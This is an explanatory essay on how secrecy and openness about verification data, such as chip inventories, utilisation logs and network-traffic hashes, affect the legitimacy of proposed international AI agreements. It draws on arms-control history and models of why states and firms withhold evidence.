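# Secrecy and legitimacy in international AI verification data

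## What verification data are and who might see them

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping it. States have verified arms control agreements for decades by photographing missile silos from satellites, sending inspectors into factories and exchanging declarations. Verification for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is still mostly a proposal. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the kinds of claims that states might want to check, including claims about the properties of a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), the safety tests that a developer applied, and the results of those tests.

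Verification data are the information used to check whether states are following international rules on AI, such as inventories of AI chips, logs of what the chips did, inspectors' notes, test results and reports of accidents. They are raw data until someone analyses or summarises them. A finding is a conclusion drawn from them, for example that a state broke a rule. States can gather some of the data without the inspected state's help, using satellites and other tools of their own, which arms controllers call national technical means. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think such tools can show the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investment in computing and power, but not the details of its computations. Getting those details requires the inspected state's cooperation, and that state will want to know who else will see them.

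As of late November 2026, no binding international regime for verifying limits on AI is on the public record, only talks and voluntary texts. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He spoke at a summit in Barbados that did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* noted. In September, the United States and China discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that it was not yet operational. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that humans must always take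 part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A France-led declaration of the same month is also non-binding.

Agreements outside AI often lack checks too. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight. AI agreements also face a technical obstacle. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, though they expect that five years of serious effort would make this possible.

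### A hypothetical agreement between the United States and China

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, constructs a deliberately demanding hypothetical case. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a specified amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. They ban undeclared or unmonitored runs above that threshold. National law requires laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, which both governments govern jointly, receives narrowly specified records of chip use and compares them with chip inventories. When the evidence points to a breach, the secretariat requests managed access, an inspection within limits that protect unrelated secrets.

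Under this bargain, both sides keep building AI, but each gains warning of what the other is doing. Daley acknowledges that a state has little reason to join if it expects a short head start to give it a lasting monopoly, and that a real regime would also need the cooperation of other states that host chips.

Daley names five things a monitor might want to know about a cluster: chip inventories, how the chips connect, how busy they are, the network traffic and the training workload. Incident reports are not on his list, but they also belong with these data because the US and Chinese governments are already discussing how to exchange them.

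| Verification data | What they record | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Number, type and location of covered chips | Whether chips have gone missing |
| Interconnection | How the chips connect, and how much data the links carry | Whether the chips could train one large model together |
| Utilisation | How much of their capacity the chips use | How much computation the site performed |
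| Network traffic | Data passing between chips | Whether the activity fits the declared job |
| Workload records | The code, model and training data of a job | Whether the job was training, and how large it was |
| Incident reports | Serious failures and near misses | Whether the other party needs a warning |

Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* how such data could support a finding through a method they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activity, and the verifier confirms the entries. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

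Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, giving it 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and verified records account for 7 million of them. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours could hold about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, far below a threshold of, say, 10^26. But roughly 350 sites with the same gap could together reach the threshold, and Scher and Thiergart expect a state that cheats to spread its run over many places. A clean account from one site is therefore weak evidence of compliance without an inventory of the others.

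### From the data centre to a public statement

One example of verification data is an hour of traffic between the chips of a declared cluster. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, Cankaya proposes collecting this traffic with a network tap, a simple device that copies what passes along a cable. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short string that changes if anyone alters the traffic and from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct it. Only the signed hash goes to the verifier, which is a rival state in Cankaya's draft and would be the joint secretariat in Daley's case. At collection, then, the inspected party can read all the traffic, while the secretariat has only the hash. Cruder methods expose more. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting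 chips and setting up cameras immediately, but they would have to walk through the data centre to do so.

In Cankaya's design, the operator then stores the readable traffic inside the monitored facility for as long as the verifier might ask about it. The traffic never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. The secretariat could hold full copies instead. It would then depend less on the operator's cooperation, but its staff could see a firm's secrets, and so could anyone who hacked or bribed them. A jointly governed secretariat would presumably employ nationals of both states, so even if only the secretariat had access, nationals of one state could see secrets from the other.

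The secretariat picks hashes at random and challenges the operator to feed the matching traffic into a sealed computing environment with no outside connection. The equipment there checks that the traffic still produces the same hash, tests whether the declared work explains it, and releases an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand. The secretariat does not need to check every record. If one record in a thousand hid forbidden work, 3,000 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of hitting at least one. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. However, the calculation covers only traffic that a tap has recorded, so it does not apply to chips in a secret building.

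Independent experts could join at the analysis stage. They might examine the taps and the software without seeing any firm's traffic, or they might hold a clearance and study the samples directly. Their work would count as an independent check only if neither the secretariat nor the inspected party controlled them.

Suppose that one hash fails to match. Cankaya points out that the cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or an error in the evaluation software, and the mismatch alone does not show which. The secretariat would ask the operator to explain, review the inventory and other monitoring, perhaps request access to the site, and then make a finding. Up to this point, the secretariat and the inspected party could keep the matter between themselves.

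When the report goes to the parties, the other government might receive one sentence or a thick file. If it doubts the sentence, it will turn to its own intelligence agencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes national intelligence among six possible layers of verification but notes that third parties find such evidence harder to verify.

Publication comes last, if at all. The public here includes journalists, academic researchers, competing firms and every government outside the agreement, even one that hosts some of the chips in question.

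Most of the equipment in this account has only been proposed. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress; whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner.

### Four things that can be open or closed

Disputes about "transparency" in verification tend to conflate four things: the raw data, the method, the reasons and the finding. The method covers how the secretariat draws its samples, which tests it applies and how large a discrepancy it tolerates. The reasons explain why the evidence in a particular case led to the conclusion and which innocent explanations the staff rejected. A regime can disclose or withhold each of the four independently, and it can choose a different audience for each.

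Existing proposals already mix openness and secrecy. Harack and colleagues list "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices, which would make much of the method public while keeping some of the data secret. Daley suggests nearly the opposite for the most sensitive assessments of what a monitoring system can detect. A cleared or jointly trusted panel would protect its methods but release its conclusions with their ranges of uncertainty. Raw data can also be shared without an official verdict. The monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, for example, sends measurements to member states, which make their own judgements.

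The reasons behind a finding are easy to overlook. If the secretariat published its whole method and announced that the earlier hash mismatch was an "equipment fault", an outsider would know how hashing works and what the secretariat concluded, but not why the staff settled on a fault and ruled out fraud. A suspicious government would press for that explanation.

### Confidentiality, opacity and legitimacy

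Confidentiality is a rule that restricts who may see data and what they may do with them. (Baker and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the protection of models, data and code against unauthorised access, especially theft.) Opacity is the condition of having to judge a finding without access to the data or methods behind it. Confidentiality often produces opacity, but only for some people. For example, a cleared analyst can read a sealed file that a newspaper reader cannot. Opacity can also arise where no rule demands secrecy, for instance because the secretariat kept poor records of its methods.

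A government that receives all the verification data may still have nobody who can analyse them. Mediafax reported that a UN official at the Barbados summit said high-income countries have around 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, compared with six in low-income countries. Many states can therefore only trust somebody else's analysis, whatever the agreement says about disclosure.

Legitimacy has two senses, and people often confuse them when arguing about secrecy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to be heeded, because its mandate is proper, its procedures are fair and it answers for its mistakes. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if the people it affects believe it has this right. It can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. A careful and honest secretariat may be widely disbelieved, and one that a powerful member has quietly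 captured may be widely trusted for years. Publishing the reasons for a finding might improve both kinds, whereas a public-relations campaign can improve only the sociological kind.

### The two arguments

The argument for confidentiality starts from the secretariat's dependence on firms and governments, which hold almost all the records and can refuse to sign, sign and deliver as little as possible, or leave. Their fear of disclosure is reasonable. Daley observes that the data which would show whether a run stayed below the threshold could also show how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, which facilities do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. Future analytical tools may extract still more from stored data. A rule requiring openness would then leave the regime with no evidence to disclose. Disclosure may also be unnecessary. The agreement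 has to satisfy Washington and Beijing, which both sit on the secretariat's governing body, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, holds that new tools could make governance credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. If a sealed device can prove that a run stayed below the threshold, publishing the traffic adds risk without adding assurance.

The argument for openness is that other people must act on a finding. A government uses it to decide whether to keep holding back, a legislature whether to approve sanctions, and a rival whether to race. Each of them will meet somebody with a motive to deny the finding. The accused state can call it a fabrication, and opponents of the agreement at home can call a clean report a whitewash. Daley expects domestic actors to use any remaining uncertainty to demand ever stricter standards. If nobody outside the secretariat can examine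 the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether a denial is honest or a finding is sound. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also hides sloppy analysis and political pressure on the staff. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power. People in other countries would also live with the consequences of a missed violation, and under full secrecy they would have to take the word of the two governments in the agreement, which have the most to hide.

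## Why firms and governments refuse to hand over data

The argument for confidentiality is that disclosure can harm a firm or state more than an agreement would benefit it. Research on arms control explains where that harm comes from, starting with the question of why states rarely agree to arm less. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and two rivals that both armed less could save much of their spending while keeping the same balance of power.

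The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspections because inspectors would learn about more than cheating. Someone who searches a military base for banned weapons also finds out how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman consider the more obvious explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, the other side would catch cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other.

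### Enough access to reassure, but not enough to endanger

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The watching state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. The first state complies only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt to arm within a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the value the deal creates compared with having no deal, which is also the most a cheat can lose. G is how much better off the cheating state would be newly armed than under punishment, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, which includes exposure through a successful attempt because the model assumes that everyone notices a newly armed state. The right side is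 the expected gain from cheating.

The formula sets a minimum for τ. When a state can arm quickly, or when new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power, its rival needs better odds of catching it. Satellites and spies sometimes provide those odds. Otherwise the state has to grant its rival access, and more access raises τ. But access also improves the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond a certain point the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal therefore needs a level of access high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe, and sometimes no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman show that if access had no military side effect, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

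How much inspectors have to see depends on the activity. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large, slow and few. Building the weapon is a smaller job, which a state could do at many military bases and pass off as testing ordinary explosives. To be as confident about weapon building as about fissile material production, inspectors would have to search far more sensitive places. Something similar may hold for AI. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because rules on smaller jobs could require monitors to intrude on minor clusters and even consumer hardware.

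A state may refuse inspections to hide a weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces, and the Admiralty privately admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, because spies could easily see one being built. A government with unreliable data centres and idle chips might likewise turn AI monitors away to hide those weaknesses.

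Iraq, the most troubling of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Full inspection might have prevented the 2003 war, but it would also have helped the United States overthrow him.

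Those inspectors worked for an international body, so the case is directly relevant to plans for an AI secretariat. In principle, the secretariat could see everything and report only whether a state complied. But each state would have to believe that the staff would report its rival's cheating and that its rival's spies could not infiltrate the secretariat.

The three settings Coe and Vaynman studied (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of all arming over two centuries, so a barrier that appeared in all three is probably common. But they had to reconstruct motives from archives and histories, and a government that fears spies can also have other reasons to refuse.

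### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, which affects how closely monitors have to look. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets monitors will come across. A fermenter is hard to monitor on both counts, since it can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain many valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

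Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970 |

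Agreements were most feasible when a technology was not widespread and its military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart, and almost absent when it was widespread and its uses were hard to tell apart. Where the only problem was telling uses apart, as with nuclear technology, states could accept close inspection because inspectors would learn little about the rest of the armed forces. Where a technology was widespread but its military uses were easy to recognise, states used their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go. Satellites moved from the most favourable category to the least. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses had both come to depend on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators then tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time.

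Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the bottom right too, with little prospect of arms control. Their evidence is indirect. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so none of their cases resembles an agreement about AI chips. They were also considering how to tell military AI systems from civilian ones, whereas the hypothetical US–China agreement concerns how much computation a training run used, regardless of who ordered it.

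In his War on the Rocks article, Daley places advanced computing between missile silos and biotechnology. A training cluster is a large building that draws power and needs cooling, which helps monitors find it. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. If instruments could reliably measure the size of a training run, distinguishability would be manageable, but integration would remain a problem because the measurements would still come from a building that holds other people's secrets.

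The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US national-security think tank, argues that applying arms control's method of counting and capping to AI is a category error. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says states compete over its inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason to doubt that a compute threshold would limit everything that matters, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could be verified, since inspectors can count chips, which are among those inputs.

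### What a rival could learn from chip records

Baker and colleagues count model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), algorithms, and training and user data among the AI industry's most sensitive information. Workload records could contain all three. A network tap that copied readable traffic between chips could also capture valuable code. A power meter would capture much less, but even crude records can help a competitor.

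Suppose the utilisation log for the site with 10,000 chips shows them all working on one job for 90 days. At the speed assumed earlier, the job took about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. That is below a threshold of 10^26, so the firm did not have to declare the run. But anyone who obtains the log knows roughly how large the run was. If the job stopped and restarted eleven times, they also know how often the cluster fails. If a similar job begins two weeks later on twice as many chips, they can guess that the first one went well.

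A government would worry about different things. Daley points out that the records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise, where it does national-security work, where its bottlenecks are and, through outages, how reliable its computing is. Exemptions would not entirely solve this, because a state that withholds the logs of one building shows its rival which building to watch.

Collateral inference, an old worry in arms control, means using data given for verification to learn secrets that are irrelevant to compliance. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman describe a 1951 CIA report in which analysts tried to work out what each superpower would learn from inspections about matters outside the agreement, such as the other's economy, training standards and equipment upkeep. The analysts thought the United States would gain relatively more of this "collateral"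 information because the Soviet Union was so closed, but they expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" on atomic research from detailed inspection.

AI records become more revealing as they accumulate. A single statement that a laboratory stayed below the threshold gives away almost nothing, but Daley warns that a long series of them may reveal the rhythm of its experiments. A rival could compare the series with satellite images, power consumption, hiring, publications and chip deliveries. Better tools could also make a log that looks harmless today informative in five years, when nobody can recall the copies.

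### How doubt leads to demands for more access

Daley's central claim is that handing over less data, though the natural response, can be self-defeating. When the parties restrict the data, the monitors cannot rule out every violation, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand more access. The inspected state then has more reason to fear spying, so it resists, which looks suspicious.

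In the example of the failed hash from the data centre, the secretariat reports that it suspects faulty equipment but is not allowed to release the traffic. Some US senators call for full copies of all traffic from Chinese sites. Beijing refuses because it expects those copies to reach American intelligence agencies, and the senators cite the refusal as evidence that the equipment was never faulty, even though everyone involved could be acting in good faith.

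Better technology can make firms and governments more reluctant to hand over data. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in a stream of records can also extract secrets from the same stream, so better detection makes disclosure riskier. As algorithms improve, developers may also need less computation to build dangerous systems. The parties might then lower the computation threshold, and monitors would have to enter sites that the original agreement did not cover.

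Daley is arguing about how such a regime would behave, and no AI regime exists to test the argument on. The loop would settle down if each concession reduced doubt more than it increased fear. It can even run in reverse, as it did in the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States then asked for access to only one Soviet production plant. It also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides signed the treaty even though they understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

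Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which he calls filterability. Evidence of compliance should be separable from the secrets around it, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for advanced computing against a determined state, though cryptographic methods are the main hope.

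### When joining is worth the risk

A simple rule captures the choice that a firm or state faces. It should join if

B − c ≥ pL

where B is the benefit of taking part, c is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the data reach a rival and L is the loss if they do. For a chip maker, B might include sales. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how foreign customers use AI chips, they might not need to ban exports to whole countries, and US firms could earn more.

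Suppose taking part is worth $300 million a year to a firm, compliance costs $50 million a year, and a leak would cost $2 billion. Before accounting for leaks, the firm gains $250 million a year, so it should join only if the annual chance of a leak is at most 12.5 per cent (250/2,000). At 15 per cent, the expected loss would be $300 million and the firm would stay out. If a confidentiality rule reduced the chance to 5 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $100 million and the firm would come out $150 million ahead.

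These figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Change to the example | Highest acceptable chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| A leak costs $5 billion | 5% |
| Compliance costs $150 million | 7.5% |
| Staying out costs the firm $100 million | 17.5% |

Firms seldom have a free choice about handing over data. Under national laws enforcing the hypothetical agreement, a government could fine firms that refused or deny them chips. Confidentiality is therefore only one way to get firms to take part. But a firm that joins under threat may still hand over as little as the law allows, or lobby its government to leave the agreement.

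The risk of a leak also grows the longer the secretariat keeps data. If a year's records have a 3 per cent chance of leaking in each year that it keeps them, the chance over five years is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.97^5). A firm that would accept the risk for one year might refuse it for five, unless old records lose their value quickly. Deleting records sooner would reduce the risk but leave less evidence for reopening a case.

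The rule is harder to apply to states. Saddam Hussein could have lost his life, and no one can put a sensible dollar figure on a lost war. When L is that large, a government may refuse even if it thinks a leak is very unlikely. B and p are also connected, because giving monitors more access makes an agreement more reassuring but also gives spies more to steal. p is probably the hardest quantity to estimate, because successful spies keep their thefts secret.

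### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 are a good case for judging whether fear of disclosure blocks agreements. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

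Much of this fits the theory. Soviet negotiators objected that compulsory inspections would let foreigners gather information unrelated to the ban, which they considered espionage. Coe and Vaynman cite a top-secret paper, written that year for the US arms control agency, which identified the main Soviet concern as the risk that inspectors on Soviet territory could find targets for an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. The superpowers eventually banned the tests that could be monitored without inspectors on the ground.

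Fear of spying is a weaker explanation for why the talks stuck between three and seven inspections a year. Khrushchev had already offered to let some inspectors in, so he must have thought the risk bearable up to a point, and four more visits a year would have meant more of the same risk. Daley stresses that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The secret paper, which is an American reading of Soviet motives, also recorded that Soviet leaders objected on principle to any authority on their territory that they did not control. A promise to keep the inspectors' data confidential would not have met that objection.

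### Trade secrets in nuclear and chemical inspections

Commercial secrets became a bigger concern when inspectors began to visit civilian industry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). During the negotiations in 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage against Western nuclear firms. Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model inspection agreement of 1971–72 (INFCIRC/153) addressed such fears by requiring the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

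The secrecy clause probably made it easier for industrial states to accept inspection, but other factors also brought them in. The superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and pressed other countries to join, and some of those countries won concessions in return. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that nuclear plants were separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors could learn little else from them. West Germany also had reason to welcome inspection, because showing Moscow that it was not building a bomb made an attack less likely. This history does not show whether West Germany would have refused without the clause.

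Chemical inspection affected a much larger industry, because civilian firms everywhere used chemicals and equipment similar to those used for weapons, while armies used chemical weapons for only a few specialised purposes. Vaynman and Volpe found that industry pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. The treaty, completed in 1992, has a Confidentiality Annex that governs what inspectors may ask for and how the inspectorate must protect it.

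Governments had secrets to protect too. In 1984 the office of the US defence secretary supported "unimpeded" inspection of all military and government-owned sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that any state could then get into sensitive American facilities just by lodging a complaint. The Soviet Union wanted inspections to be voluntary until it began to change its position in the mid-1980s. Protection for trade secrets may well have helped to win over the chemical industry, but it cannot explain the Soviet change. Another reason for the agreement, based on Vaynman and Volpe's classification, is that chemical weapons were marginal enough for armies to let inspectors near them.

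### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection body. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added verification, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley lists commercial confidentiality among the disputes that caused the talks to fail, along with biodefence (research on protection against biological attack) and export controls.

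Biodefence may have mattered more to Washington than business secrets did. Ten years earlier, the United States had opposed stronger monitoring even though it had discovered an enormous Soviet biological weapons programme and could not be sure that all of it was gone. A history that Coe and Vaynman quote concludes that it did so primarily to protect its own biodefence programme. Its secrets must have seemed very valuable, since protecting them meant giving up a chance to inspect Russian laboratories.

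That evidence concerns 1991 and does not settle the reason for the refusal in 2001. A government could also have rejected the protocol because it expected to learn too little. Monitors who visit a vaccine plant may learn a company's methods and still not know whether the plant could make a weapon. In the participation rule, B would then be small and L large, and a state's refusal alone does not show which of the two caused it.

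### Governments that do not want a deal

All these explanations assume that both governments would want an agreement if they could have one safely. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the problem of sharing evidence without helping spies becomes relevant only once adversaries are open to a bargain, and that at present they do not seem to be. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to overturn it.

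"Impossible" is too strong, since the United States and the Soviet Union also had opposed objectives when they signed the INF Treaty. But the weaker version of the point applies to AI. A state that expects to win a lasting lead, the exception that Daley concedes, might complain about spying when it actually objects to the agreement itself, and no amount of confidentiality would satisfy it.

### Secrecy as a pretext

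Security objections to inspection can hide other motives. The Soviet armed forces had long resisted inspection on security grounds, but when the political leadership looked into the matter in the mid-1980s, during the INF talks, it concluded that the military was mostly hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Inspectors might embarrass the generals, but they would barely affect the balance of power. The Soviet Union then dropped its opposition to inspections, as Coe and Vaynman recount from memoirs and Politburo records. An AI firm could likewise invoke trade secrets to hide poor safety testing or an embarrassing accident.

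Senior American officials made the opposite mistake with Iraq. They took its obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons when there were none, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might also be protecting itself.

Refusal is poor evidence of cheating when many honest states would refuse too. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that 90 per cent of cheats would refuse an inspection. If 60 per cent of honest states would also refuse because the inspection threatens real secrets, a refusal should raise the monitor's suspicion only to about 39 per cent. If just 10 per cent of honest states would refuse, it should raise suspicion to about 79 per cent. Inspections that protect secrets are therefore useful even when a state refuses them, because honest states have less reason to refuse.

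Demands for openness can be pretexts as well. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and give the United States the moral high ground. The agencies that objected to unimpeded chemical inspections in 1984 disliked this tactic. Coe and Vaynman quote their view that the United States should not "table proposals it cannot itself accept".

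## Confidential reporting: what it draws out and how it fails

Governments and firms that refuse to publish evidence will sometimes share it in private. Scholars had mostly treated international organisations as a way to collect information from some members and pass it to the rest. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2020) argue that an organisation that can also keep information secret will receive evidence that nobody would provide if it were going to be passed on.

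A state that has satellite photographs of a rival breaking an agreement may get the rival punished by publishing them. Carnegie and Carson call this gain the incrimination benefit, a term that also covers evidence that clears whoever holds it. But the rival also learns what the satellite can see, and will hide its next violation better. This loss is the adaptation cost. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian forces went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. In 1963, after the United States had publicised its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba, the CIA complained in a memorandum that the Soviets would "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". For a firm, the adaptation cost comes from competitors, who can exploit what they learn about its prices, suppliers and production.

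Carnegie and Carson think that publishing a conclusion without the details usually fails, because the audience cannot check the claim and knows that the accuser has a stake in the outcome. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' input costs, saying that disclosure would help competitors. The European Union could not tell whether the figures were a real trade secret or proof of subsidies. Sharing the details only with allies does not help much. For example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to act on it.

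Carnegie and Carson state their theory in words, but a little algebra makes its conditions clearer. Let I be the incrimination benefit of full publication and A the adaptation cost. A state publishes if I > A. If it goes to an organisation instead, it keeps only a share v of the benefit, because others have to take the organisation's word, and bears only a share r of the cost, because secrets sometimes escape. It submits the evidence if

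vI > rA

Suppose I is 10 and A is 40, so the state will not publish. If the organisation persuades most of its audience (v = 0.8) and rarely leaks (r = 0.125), the benefit is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the expected loss is 0.125 × 40 = 5, so the state submits. If the organisation persuades fewer people (v = 0.4), the benefit falls to 4 and the state stays silent, even though the risk of a leak is the same. The organisation therefore needs a reputation for honest analysis as well as good security.

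The theory explains why China might tell an AI secretariat about a hidden American data centre, and why a firm under suspicion might open its logs to clear itself. But it does not explain why a firm that had broken the rules would hand over the logs that prove it. Carnegie and Carson expect anyone in that position to say nothing, however good the safeguards. The secretariat would therefore still depend on national law for routine records.

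### From a tip to a public finding

If American intelligence intercepted a message about an undeclared Chinese cluster, a briefing team could show it to a few senior officials at the secretariat, who would use a safe to store anything the team left behind. Bulkier evidence, such as a firm's records, would also require a secure computer system, rules about who may open which file, and penalties for staff who leak. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his or her organisation had built a parallel computer system just for sensitive technical details.

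The staff then have to decide whether the tip is credible. They compare it with other submissions and public sources, and they may need skills new to the organisation. The IAEA added experts in satellite images, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) needed economists who understood how firms behave. Carnegie and Carson think a record of rejecting bad evidence helps an organisation, because it shows the staff do not take accusations at face value.

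If the tip holds up, the secretariat can use it to look for evidence that it is free to show. It asks to visit the building, and its inspectors count the chips there. Its report can then rest on the count and leave out the intercepted message. Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, describes the IAEA doing this when American intelligence allowed it to insist on visiting additional nuclear sites in Iran. This protects the source imperfectly, because Chinese officials would surely ask how the inspectors knew where to look. An organisation without inspectors can only compare what its members send it.

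Finally, the secretariat releases a conclusion. It might write a full report for a small group and a redacted version for everyone else. Carnegie and Carson concede that member states must then trust a conclusion based on evidence they have not seen, and that secrecy raises the risk of corruption.

### What the four case studies found

Carnegie and Carson collected data on 106 international organisations and found that almost half had some process for handling sensitive information. The International Monetary Fund, for example, sorts sensitive banking documents into three tiers. Confidentiality could be common without working, so Carnegie and Carson also looked at what happened when organisations strengthened or weakened it.

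| Field | Change in the rules | Evidence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | The IAEA began to accept members' intelligence about other members in the early 1990s | Data on intelligence disclosures; case studies of 14 countries | More intelligence sharing and fewer suspected facilities |
| Trade | The WTO strengthened its protection of business secrets | Redactions in dispute documents; trade by industry; four disputes | More sensitive information and more trade in the industries concerned |
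| War crimes | The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda developed ways to protect intelligence | Intelligence disclosures, indictments and arrests | Intelligence helped to indict leaders, including Slobodan Milošević |
| Foreign investment | The World Bank's arbitration centre became more open | Share of documents disclosed; mix of cases; a regression | Openness can damage an organisation's work |

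The published summaries of the nuclear and trade chapters give the direction of these effects but not their size. The size matters because a secretariat that gets one extra tip a year is in a very different position from one that gets fifty.

Carnegie and Carson (2020) say the analysis in their chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* covers every proliferation case. Part of this work had already appeared in the American Journal of Political Science as *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). But only five of the 14 countries have years on both sides of the reform, so the before-and-after comparison rests on those five: Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan. Eight of the other case studies end by 1991 (Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iraq, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan), and Syria's starts in 2000. Israel and Pakistan were also American partners, and the theory predicts that Washington would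 keep quiet about them anyway.

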